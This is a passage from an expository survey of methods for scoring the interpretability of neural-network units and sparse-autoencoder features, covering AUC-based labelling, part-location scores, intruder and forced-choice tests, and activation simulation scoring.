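*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) still uses human labels, but only for whole images. Its method, INVERT, averages each activation map into one number and replaces IoU with AUC, which compares every image that has the concept with every image that lacks it. INVERT then searches for the concept or formula with the highest AUC. It needs no activation threshold, and a standard significance test shows whether the two groups of images differ by more than chance. The test result is weaker evidence than it looks when the search has picked the best of more than a thousand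 concepts.

INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of the output units in three ImageNet classifiers, while Network Dissection found it for about 19%. The comparison puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage, because the method had to use rectangles drawn around objects instead of outlines. The two methods were nearly equal on two networks that outline objects.

AUC is biased towards narrow labels. Suppose a unit responds about equally to ten ImageNet classes of truck and to nothing else. "Garbage truck" covers only a tenth of the images that activate the unit, but its AUC would be above 0.99, because the other trucks make up less than 1% of the images without that label. If the unit responds slightly more to garbage trucks than to other trucks, the narrow label can even score higher than a label for all ten classes. Bykov and colleagues found this pattern and required labels to cover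 a minimum share of images. For one unit, the best formula named three kinds of large vehicle, covered 0.3% of images and had an AUC of 0.96. When they required coverage of at least 1%, the best formula's AUC fell to 0.82.

The list of labels also remains a limit. INVERT labelled one unit "African chameleon" until the researchers added images with Chinese watermarks and a label for them. It then labelled the unit "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

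### Testing a description on generated images

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, wanted one test for all these methods. They objected that comparing a label with a human description shows only whether it fits the strongest images. Their test has three steps:

1. Give the description to a text-to-image model and generate images of it, 50 in most of their experiments.
2. Run these images and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and record the unit's average activation on each.
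3. Compare the two groups by AUC and by the mean activation difference, which is (mean on generated images − mean on control images) / standard deviation on control images.

For output units, whose correct labels are known, correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. Kopf and colleagues then tested 50 units near the end of each of six networks.

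| Network and training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has an advantage in this table because it chooses its labels by AUC. On the mean activation difference, CLIP-Dissect came first in all four convolutional networks. MILAN scored close to chance, although its descriptions had matched human ones better than those of the earlier methods. It often produced phrases such as "white areas", which are hard for an image generator to draw, so a low score can result from either a wrong description or a poor picture of a correct one.

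Scoring with generated images also favours narrow descriptions, because it measures precision but barely measures recall. Every generated image follows the description, so the images can show that a unit doesn't respond to something described, but none are made to show what the description omits. For example, if a unit responds to all buses, "red double-decker bus" would produce images that all activate it. The other buses make up about 0.3% of an ImageNet control set, too few to lower the AUC noticeably. "Vehicle" would produce images of cars and boats, which would not activate the unit.

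### Vision scores in 2025 and 2026

Beam search can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* replaces it with a search that always finds the best formula of a given length. With overlapping concepts, beam search had returned a different formula for 9% of units in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. The best formulas scored only slightly higher, raising the average IoU of the affected ResNet-18 units from 0.073 to 0.077.

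Even when two formulas have the same IoU, one can be misleading. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The images contain no ball pits in dining rooms, so this claim was untested. The formula from the optimal search excluded dining rooms only for flowers.

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) also uses generated images, to test descriptions of neurons in the visual system of monkeys. A language model turns each description into 15 detailed scenes, an image generator draws them, and the researchers run the pictures through a "digital twin", a model that stands in for the real neuron. The researchers instruct the language model to vary the scenes, but to use only the smallest size where a description gives a range. A description that is wrong about the larger sizes could therefore still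 pass.

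## Scores based on where object parts lie

Network Dissection compares the area of a unit's response with the area of a concept. Other early scores use only the position of the response to measure whether a filter consistently responds to the same part of an object, such as a wheel or a beak.

### Filters as part detectors

In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) scored filters in VGG-16 as detectors of vehicle parts. They cropped each photograph to the vehicle and resized its shorter side to 224 pixels. They counted a detection as correct if it lay within 56 pixels of the part's labelled position.

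Their score, average precision (AP), is higher when a filter finds many instances of a part with few false detections among its strongest responses. To calculate it, researchers rank all detections from strongest to weakest. Each time a detection matches a new instance of the part, they record the share of detections so far that are correct. They then add up these shares and divide by the number of instances in the images.

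Suppose the images contain four wheels. A filter's first, second and fourth detections each find a different wheel, its third is wrong, and it misses the fourth wheel. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, judged against the part labels. It is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4 at the three correct detections, and the missed wheel counts as 0, so the average precision (AP) is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69.

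For seven labelled points on cars, the best single filter for each point had an average AP of 0.38. Wang and colleagues suspected that patterns across many filters represent parts better than single filters do. They clustered these patterns, and the best cluster for each point averaged 0.45. A classifier trained on the part labels reached 0.58, so the layer held more information about parts than single filters or clusters captured.

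In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari tested how well filters in an AlexNet trained for object detection could detect 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. They required a detection to overlap the box around a part with an IoU of at least 0.4, but otherwise made the test easy. They searched only inside the boxes around whole objects, used images from the network's training set, and trained a small model for each filter and part to shift and resize the detections. This last adjustment raised the mean AP of the best single filters in the fifth layer from 6.1% to 19.0%.

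The researchers also searched for the combination of filters that best detected each part, which raised the mean AP to 24.2%. Using all 256 filters lowered it to 9.2%, because irrelevant filters added many false detections. Combining the filters that performed best individually did not help either (18.8%), because they often detected the same instances.

By the main criterion of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, a part "emerges" if the best combination of filters has an AP above 30%. Of the 105 parts, 34 did, including some that no single filter detects that well. They do not give a total for single filters, but of the 27 parts whose results they list, seven pass 30% with one filter and ten with a combination. The three that need a combination are the aeroplane body, cow head and horse leg.

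The count also depends heavily on the criterion. If a combination only has to find more than half of a part's instances, regardless of false detections, 71 parts pass. When people looked at the ten images that most activated a filter for each kind of object, they found filters for 59 of the annotated parts. This is unsurprisingly higher than the count under the stricter criterion, because people saw only the strongest examples.

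Even by the human test, only about 7% of filters responded to a part of any given kind of object. One filter responded to wheels in images of cars, legs in images of cows and paws in images of cats. The AP test covers one kind of object at a time, so such a filter could score well on all three parts without any sign that it was polysemantic.

### Location instability

AP requires a label for the part that the filter detects. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced location instability, a score that does not need that label, and used it to evaluate a method that splits each filter's responses into several patterns. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) then applied the score to whole filters.

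The score assumes that if a filter always responds to an animal's shoulder, the distance from that response to the animal's head will stay about the same across images. It therefore needs labels for a few landmarks (the centres of named parts), but the part the filter detects does not need a name and can be something like half a head.

For each image, let p be the position of the filter's highest activation and q the position of a landmark. With w and h for the image's width and height, the normalised distance is

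d = |p − q| / √(w² + h²)

Among the images that contain a given landmark, the researchers take the 100 where the filter's peak is highest and calculate the standard deviation of d. They average these standard deviations over the landmarks to score a filter, and average the filter scores to score a layer. Lower scores are better.

Suppose four images each measure 300 by 400 pixels, so the diagonal is 500 pixels. Filter A always responds near the shoulder, while filter B responds to the head in two images and to a front leg in the other two.

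| Distance in pixels | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Standard deviation of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A to head | 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 0.014 |
| Filter A to torso | 100 | 110 | 90 | 100 | 0.014 |
| Filter B to head | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 0.15 |
| Filter B to torso | 150 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 0.05 |

Filter A has an instability of 0.014, and filter B has an instability of 0.10, the average of 0.15 and 0.05. A layer with only these two filters would score 0.057.

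The formula uses distance but not direction, so it can miss some movements. With only two landmarks, two positions can be the same distances from both, one on each side of the line through them, and a filter that jumped between those positions would get a perfect score. A third landmark helps only if it lies well away from that line. Zhang and colleagues used just two landmarks, the head and the front legs, in their test on 30 kinds of animal.

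A filter can also get a bad score for following its part correctly. In the longer journal version, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) give the example of a snake, where the distance between head and tail changes as it moves. They conclude that how to evaluate filters is "still an open problem".

### Training filters to stay on one part

Zhang and colleagues used location instability to test "interpretable CNNs", networks they had modified so that each filter in the last convolutional layers would respond to one part of one kind of object. The modification needs no part labels.

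The first is an extra term in the training objective, the filter loss. For a filter whose activation map has n by n positions, the researchers define n² templates. Each template is highest at one position and falls to negative values further away. One more template is negative everywhere and stands for images without the part. With X for the filter's activation maps and T for the templates, the loss is

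Loss = −MI(X; T)

MI stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A filter reduces this loss when its activation has a single compact peak on images of one category and it stays inactive on all other images.

The second change is a mask that removes activations far from the filter's highest activation in each image. The network applies it by multiplying the filter's activation map by the template centred at that point.

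The researchers also measured part interpretability, which adapts Network Dissection's IoU. For each image containing a given part, they checked whether the IoU between the filter's active region and the part exceeded 0.2. They calculated the share of images that passed for each part and used the highest share as the filter's score.

The table gives averages for networks that each recognise one of six kinds of animal. The columns for an added ordinary layer and for the mask alone come from the journal version.

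| Network | Part interpretability, ordinary | Part interpretability, mask and loss | Instability, ordinary | Instability, extra ordinary layer | Instability, mask only | Instability, mask and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
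| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

The modified networks do much better on both scores, but the filter loss contributes little to the drop in instability. Networks with only the mask have almost the same instability, and for VGG-16 it is slightly lower. Zhang and colleagues report that the loss does reduce instability in the first of the two modified layers.

Part of the original improvement also came from depth, because the modified networks had one more convolutional layer than the ordinary ones. On a collection of bird photographs, adding an ordinary layer to VGG-16 lowered its instability from 0.137 to 0.097, about two-thirds of the way to the modified network's 0.076.

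The training method also encourages the properties that the scores measure. The researchers calculated part interpretability after the mask had removed stray activations that would have lowered the IoU. The journal version adds a third score, "semantic purity", which is the share of a filter's activation that falls inside the mask. The filter loss raised it from 0.370 to 0.566 in VGG-16, but a rise was almost guaranteed because the loss penalises activation outside the templates used as masks. Location instability is a more independent test, because neither the loss nor the mask uses landmarks. A filter could satisfy both by having a single peak, even if that peak fell on the head in one image and on a leg in the next.

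Averaging over filters does not give a higher score for detecting a wider variety of parts either. The researchers named the parts that the modified filters detected and found that 75% of the filters in the horse network responded to the torso. Network Dissection's count of unique detectors would include the torso only once.

The effect on accuracy depended on the task. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 95.4% in recognising one kind of animal, but rose from 89.7% to 91.6% in telling six kinds apart.

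### Consistency and stability of prototypes

Part-prototype networks, which began with ProtoPNet in 2019, are image classifiers designed to recognize objects by their parts. A prototype is a learned list of numbers that the network compares with the activations at every position in an image. The network might classify a bird as a particular species because one region closely matches a prototype for that species' head and another matches a prototype for its wing.

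Researchers had mostly used a few example images to support the explanations that part-prototype networks give. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) proposed two scores based on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with labelled positions for 15 body parts. For each test image of a prototype's species, the researchers drew a 72-by-72-pixel box around the area that best matched the prototype and listed the labelled parts inside it.

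A prototype is consistent if its box contains the same object part in at least 80% of the images. For a species with 30 test images, a part such as the beak must appear in the box in at least 24 of them. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that are consistent.

The stability score is the share of images in which the box still contains exactly the same parts after random noise is added, averaged over all prototypes.

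ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6%, depending on the backbone (the standard network that supplies the activations), so most of its prototypes did not stay on one part, despite the convincing examples. Huang and colleagues also built a network to improve consistency and stability, and trained it without part labels. With a ResNet-34 backbone, it raised consistency from ProtoPNet's 15.1% to 70.6%, stability from 53.8% to 72.1% and accuracy from 79.2% to 84.0%.

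Later papers routinely report both scores in a results table. In *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) obtained 62.3% consistency and 79.5% stability with ResNet-34 and reported an improvement over earlier work. But they compared their results with the basic version of Huang's network, which has 52.9% consistency. The full version has higher consistency than theirs, at 70.6%, but lower stability.

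Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, published the following comparison, in which OPAL is their own network.

| Network | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |

The rows are not fully comparable. The figures for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool match the earlier results with a ResNet-152 backbone, while OPAL's main experiments use the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny. The choice of backbone affects the scores, as ProtoPool's consistency had ranged from 32.4% to 48.5% across five backbones. LucidPPN also has an advantage on consistency because its training uses part outlines produced by another model.

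Comparisons within one network are more reliable, and they can reveal changes that barely affect accuracy. When Carretero and colleagues removed two components that tie each of OPAL's prototypes to a distinct region, consistency fell from 50.5% to 40.3% and stability from 75.9% to 65.1%, while accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%.

A high stability score means little if consistency is low, because a prototype that always lands on empty background gets a perfect one. Its box contains no labelled parts before or after the noise. ProtoPShare has the lowest consistency in the table but a higher stability than ProtoPNet.

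### When position is misleading

Scores based on position work best when objects vary in pose. If every photograph shows a car from the left and the car fills the frame, the front wheel is always in nearly the same place. A filter that always peaked at the same point in the image, regardless of what was there, would then have low location instability. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by testing on animals, whose parts move relative to one another.

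Conversely, a filter that detects a colour or texture can appear unstable even if it responds perfectly. A filter for stripes, for example, may land on a zebra's neck in one image and its leg in another. But a colour can pass as a part if it occurs in only one place. If a species has red feathers only on its head, a prototype for "red" will land on the head every time. The consistency score would count it as consistent, because the test uses only images of that species.

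These scores also depend on part labels, which few image collections have. Wang and colleagues had to annotate parts in about 10,000 images because existing labels covered so little of each vehicle. People in Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' test named 29 parts that the collection's labels did not include, such as the spokes of a bicycle and the belly of a horse. Carretero and colleagues measured accuracy on five main collections but could calculate consistency and stability only for the bird collection, because the other four had no part labels.

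## Odd-one-out and forced-choice tests that need no description

Some tests score a feature without part labels or a written description. A judge sees inputs that activate the feature and either picks out an added input that does not belong or chooses which of two new inputs belongs with them. The score is the share of correct answers.

### Finding the word that does not belong

The odd-one-out test comes from research on topic models, programs that find themes in a collection of documents. A topic gives every word a probability, and its most probable words usually suggest a subject, such as "film", "theater" and "director". Researchers had mostly judged topic models by how well they predicted the words in new documents. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether the topics made sense to people. Their word intrusion test has three steps:

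1. Take the five most probable words in a topic.
2. Add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so that it does not stand out merely by being rare.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask people which one does not belong.

The topic's score is the share of people who choose the intruder, and guessing among six words gives 17%. Most people easily find "apple" among "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". One topic scored badly because its top words included "taxis" alongside "committee", "legislation" and "republican", and seven of the eight people who saw it mistook "taxis" for the intruder.

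Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The correlated topic model usually predicted new documents best but did worst in tests with people, and models that predicted better generally had lower intrusion scores. But the correlated topic model learns topics that are related to one another, so its intruders may have come from topics close to the one under test. A coherent topic can therefore get a low score because its intruder was hard to spot.

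In *SPINE* (2017), Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues applied the test to sparse autoencoders, six years before researchers used them widely on language models. They started from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of 300 numbers, and trained an autoencoder to convert each list into 1,000 features, most of them inactive for any given word. For each of 300 features, three crowd workers tried to pick out an intruder mixed in with the four words that activated the feature most. The table shows how often the majority was right, compared with 20% for guessing.

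| Starting embeddings | Original numbers | Earlier sparse method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The gap is too large to be sampling error, but Subramanian and colleagues had chosen their autoencoder's settings using an automated coherence measure that correlates with human judgements.

That measure came from topic modelling, where it had replaced people almost completely. The usual version, NPMI, is high for two words a and b that occur near each other more often than chance would predict:

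NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed 40 papers that introduced neural topic models and claimed more coherent topics. None had systematically tested the topics on people. When Hoyle and colleagues did so for three models, one scored clearly highest on NPMI, an automated measure, but the human results were mixed. That model did best on word intrusion, while an older model did best when people rated the topics directly. Even the best automated measures showed a significant difference about a fifth of the time when human scores showed none.

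The same study shows that the intrusion test can fail on a sensible topic. One topic's top words included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market" and "broker". These words often appear together in property listings, so their connection is obvious to someone thinking of listings, but they otherwise have little resemblance to each other. Only 23% of workers found the intruder.

### Choosing between two images

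*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar test for units in GoogLeNet. A participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. The participant then sees two new photographs, one from each extreme, and has to choose which one activates the unit more. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

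The researchers tested whether feature visualisations, synthetic images that a program adjusts until they activate a unit very strongly, help people understand units. Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs. In a second experiment, 23 participants also did better with photographs, and there was no significant difference between experts and non-experts. When the only reference was one strongly activating photograph, accuracy was 73%.

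Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by using the most extreme photographs as the two choices, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. A person who can tell those photographs apart may still be unable to predict the unit's response to an ordinary one.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the test to compare nine networks. Over 1,900 crowd workers gave more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed every quality check. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images.

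With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest, and the two most modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly lower. Network Dissection's count of unique detectors had ranked ResNet above GoogLeNet. The two results are compatible because the forced-choice score averages over units, and a larger network can detect more concepts without its typical unit becoming clearer.

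The researchers then repeated the test on two networks, using slightly less extreme photographs as the choices, from around the 99th percentile of each unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Units that had been easy in the first version did not reliably stay easy. The 80% figure therefore applies only to the extremes of a unit's activations.

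### Replacing people with an image-similarity model

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about $25,000, so researchers looked for a substitute for the participants. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) proposed an Interpretability Index, the average similarity among the five images that most activate a feature. They measured similarity mainly with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in an image classifier. To check LPIPS against people, they had a program take the forced-choice test by choosing the photograph closest to any one of the nine strong references. Its choices matched people's with an AUC of up to 0.71 in the early layers of a ResNet-50, and less well in later layers.

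Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, obtained a much closer match with the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). They used DreamSim, a model trained to agree with people about which images look alike. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating photographs, E⁺ and E⁻ the two sets of references, and s the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

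p = σ(α × [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and the researchers set the constant α using human results for 5% of the units. The expression in square brackets is large when each photograph looks more like its own set of references than like the other set. A unit's MIS is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

The MIS had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy across units. Only about 30 people had judged each unit, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimate that the resulting noise would limit even a perfect measure to a correlation of about 0.82. For averages over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98. To test the score's predictions, the researchers picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks, then recruited 236 new participants. People did better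 on the high-scoring units than on randomly chosen ones, and worse on the low-scoring units.

Because they didn't need paid participants, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. In a ResNet-50 that they followed through training, the average MIS peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the images, then declined as accuracy rose. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a high score may only mean that a unit responds to something simple. In a first trial on sparse autoencoders, they found no systematic difference between the autoencoders' features and the original units.

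Later indices also measure the similarity between images that activate a feature. The MonoSemanticity score, from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), averages the similarity of all pairs of images in a large collection, giving more weight to images that activate the feature strongly. This removes the need to choose how many top images to use. A separate image network computes the similarities, so the score depends on which images that network represents as similar.

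*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) uses no separate network. To score a feature, it takes two images that activate the feature and compares the full sets of dictionary features active on each, by default using the IoU of the two sets. The score therefore depends on the dictionary it is meant to evaluate. Any two such images share at least the feature being scored, so the minimum IoU is 1/3 if each image activates two features and 1/63 if each activates 32. This gives sparser dictionaries an advantage that is unrelated to what their features respond to.

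### Intruders among text excerpts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted word intrusion to sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model, SmolLM2. Their test, intruder detection, uses no written description, so a wrong description cannot lower the score. The test has four steps:

1. Sort a feature's active excerpts by activation, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles) and choose one decile at random.
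2. Draw four excerpts of 32 tokens from that decile and highlight the tokens on which the feature is active.
3. Add an excerpt that activates other features but not this one, with a similar number of randomly chosen tokens highlighted.
4. Ask a person or a language model which of the five is the intruder.

Paulo and Belrose judged 56 features themselves and were right 65% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. They were right more than 80% of the time on a third of the features, and less than 30% of the time on one in seven.

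People judged stronger activations more accurately, averaging 78% on the highest deciles. Accuracy was clearly lower on the lowest decile but still well above chance, and for the most interpretable features it stayed above 75% even there. Testing the whole range of activations is more demanding than testing only the strongest, because a feature has to make sense throughout that range to get a high average.

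Across the 56 features, the accuracy of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 correlated with human accuracy at 0.84. With so few features, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.90. Two people who judged a smaller set of 40 features agreed about as well, with a correlation of 0.87. People were more accurate than Claude on most features, so there was little sign that Claude relied on patterns people cannot see. Results depended on the model, since Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders and its accuracy correlated with human accuracy at 0.64.

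Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a feature's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. All five excerpts now activated the same feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If the decile did not affect what an excerpt looked like, accuracy would be 20%. A larger Llama model found a weak excerpt among the strongest ones 51% of the time, but a strong excerpt among weak ones only about 13% of the time. In the second case, a weak excerpt probably often looked odder than the strong one. The 51% is evidence that many features do not respond to the same thing at every strength.

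Their second method, example-embedding scoring, works much like the MIS but takes less compute. A small model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers. The test then checks whether a new active excerpt is closer to other active excerpts than to inactive ones, does the reverse for a new inactive excerpt, and summarises the comparisons as an AUC. The scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human intruder accuracy. The method compares whole excerpts and takes little account of the highlighted tokens, which are often what matters.

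Counting interpretable features with intruder detection requires a cut-off. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests 141 features from a model that predicts the structure of proteins and related molecules, and counts a feature as interpretable if accuracy is at least 50%. If accuracy only had to be significantly better than guessing, 61 would count.

### Resemblance without a name

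In all of these tests, the judge can succeed by seeing a resemblance, even one that nobody can name. Paulo and Belrose consider this an advantage, since a feature may have a clear meaning that no short phrase captures. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image. But a correct answer does not show what the judge relied on. If a unit's strongest images all show dogs on grass, people can choose correctly by looking for dogs, grass or the colour green, though the unit may respond to only one of these.

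A polysemantic feature can also score well. Suppose a feature responds equally often to two unrelated concepts, and a judge always recognises examples of the same concept. The four active excerpts all show one concept in 1/8 of tests and split two and two in 3/8. In both cases the judge finds the intruder because it is the only excerpt that matches no other. In the remaining half of the tests the excerpts split three to one, so the judge has to guess between the intruder and the single unmatched active excerpt. The expected accuracy is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 75%. With three equally common concepts it is still 56%, enough to pass a 50% cut-off. Forced choice can be even easier to pass, because a photograph may need to resemble only some of the nine references. Indices that average the similarity of all pairs are stricter, since every pair of images from different concepts lowers the average.

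None of the tests can detect that a feature is inactive on most inputs of the kind it seems to represent. Suppose one text in 1,000 is about cricket, and a feature is active on a tenth of those texts and on nothing else. All four active excerpts will be about cricket. An intruder drawn at random from the inactive texts will also be about cricket in only about one test in 1,100. A good judge will therefore be right almost every time, even though the feature is inactive on 90% of the texts about cricket. Running more tests would only measure this near-perfect score more precisely.

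To find the missing cases, researchers have to search for or create inactive inputs that resemble the active ones. Tian and colleagues created them by having a language model imitate each feature's active texts.

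## Simulation scoring: predicting activations from a description

In simulation scoring, a language model reads a written description of a feature and predicts the feature's activation on every token of some new excerpts. The excerpts can come from any text, including text on which the feature stays inactive. The score measures how closely the predictions follow the real activations. OpenAI introduced the method in May 2023 and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 48 feed-forward layers of 6,400 neurons each.

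### From activations to words and back

GPT-4 served as both the explainer and the simulator, which is OpenAI's name for a scorer that predicts an activation for every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, set out the procedure before trying to improve it:

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and record every neuron's activation on every token.
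2. For the neuron in question, find the five excerpts that contain its highest activations.
3. Show the explainer these excerpts as a list of tokens and activations, and ask for a short description of what makes the neuron active.
4. Give the simulator the description and some excerpts that the explainer has not seen, and have it predict the activation on each token.
5. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

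The explainer writes the description using only the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) recounts that showing the explainer more than five excerpts did not significantly raise the scores, and that including excerpts with weaker activations lowered them.

The simulator predicts on a scale from 0 to 10. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so OpenAI averaged the numbers on the scale, weighting each by its probability. If 0 and 8 were the only possibilities and equally likely, the prediction was 4. OpenAI's public interface did not reveal these probabilities for GPT-4, so outside researchers, including Lee and colleagues, used versions of GPT-3.5 as the simulator. Some later researchers have the model write the numbers instead. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which includes simulation among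 its four scores, asks Google's Gemini Flash for a list of numbers between 0 and 10.

### An example with twelve tokens

Suppose a feature is active on "stop" in the phrase "don't stop", and the explainer describes it as "the word stop". The test uses two invented excerpts, "Please don't stop the music" and "The train leaves at noon today".

| | Please | don | 't | stop | the | music | Six tokens of the other excerpt |
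|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 | all 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | all 0 |

The formula for the Pearson correlation gives

r = 64 / √(74 × 58.67) = 0.97

Replacing the sentence about the train with "We met at the bus stop" lowers the score to 0.63, because the feature is inactive on this "stop" but the simulator again predicts 8. The feature and its description are the same, but the test now includes a case the description gets wrong.

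A prediction of 8 does not stand for any particular activation, because one neuron's activations may run from 0 to 2 and another's from 0 to 50. OpenAI therefore assumed that the predictions could be calibrated, which means stretching and shifting them to fit the real activations as closely as possible. With a for the real activations, c for the predictions, a bar for a mean and s for a standard deviation, the best fit is

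calibrated prediction = ā + r × (sₐ / s꜀) × (c − c̄)

In the first version of the example, calibration turns a prediction of 8 into 9 and a prediction of 0 into 0.27. The calibrated predictions account for a share r² of the variation in the real activations, which is 94% in the first version and 40% in the second. Computing the score doesn't require calibration, because stretching and shifting the predictions leaves the correlation unchanged. So a simulator's score isn't lowered if its predictions are all half as large as they should be.

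### Random excerpts and top excerpts

OpenAI chose the test excerpts in two ways. Random-only scoring draws them at random from the collection. Top-and-random scoring mixes five excerpts that contain very high activations with five random ones.

Random excerpts give a fairer picture of what a feature normally does, but ten of them contain only 640 tokens. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a polysemantic feature that responds to mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. If those tokens are scattered evenly, ten random excerpts have about a 6% chance of including any of them. In the other 94% of tests, the real activations don't vary, so the correlation is undefined.

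Top-and-random sampling guarantees that the feature is active somewhere in the test. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), OpenAI also used it to learn how well its method would work if someone solved the problem of neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which no short description can cover.

But the explainer also saw only top excerpts, so half of the test covers the activation range the description was written to fit. Moderate activations affect the score only if the random excerpts happen to contain some. If all the strongest excerpts for the imaginary feature mention Socrates, the description "mentions of Socrates" could get a nearly perfect score, and Los Angeles would almost never come up in the test.

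### The neurons of GPT-2 XL

Most of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons got low scores. In layer 10, the average top-and-random score was 0.147, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about 2% of the variation in activations. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI said that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

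Scores were lower in later layers, and Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. This may be partly because later layers combine more information from the surrounding text, which is harder to describe in a sentence. OpenAI also found that scores dropped sharply in larger models, possibly for the same reason.

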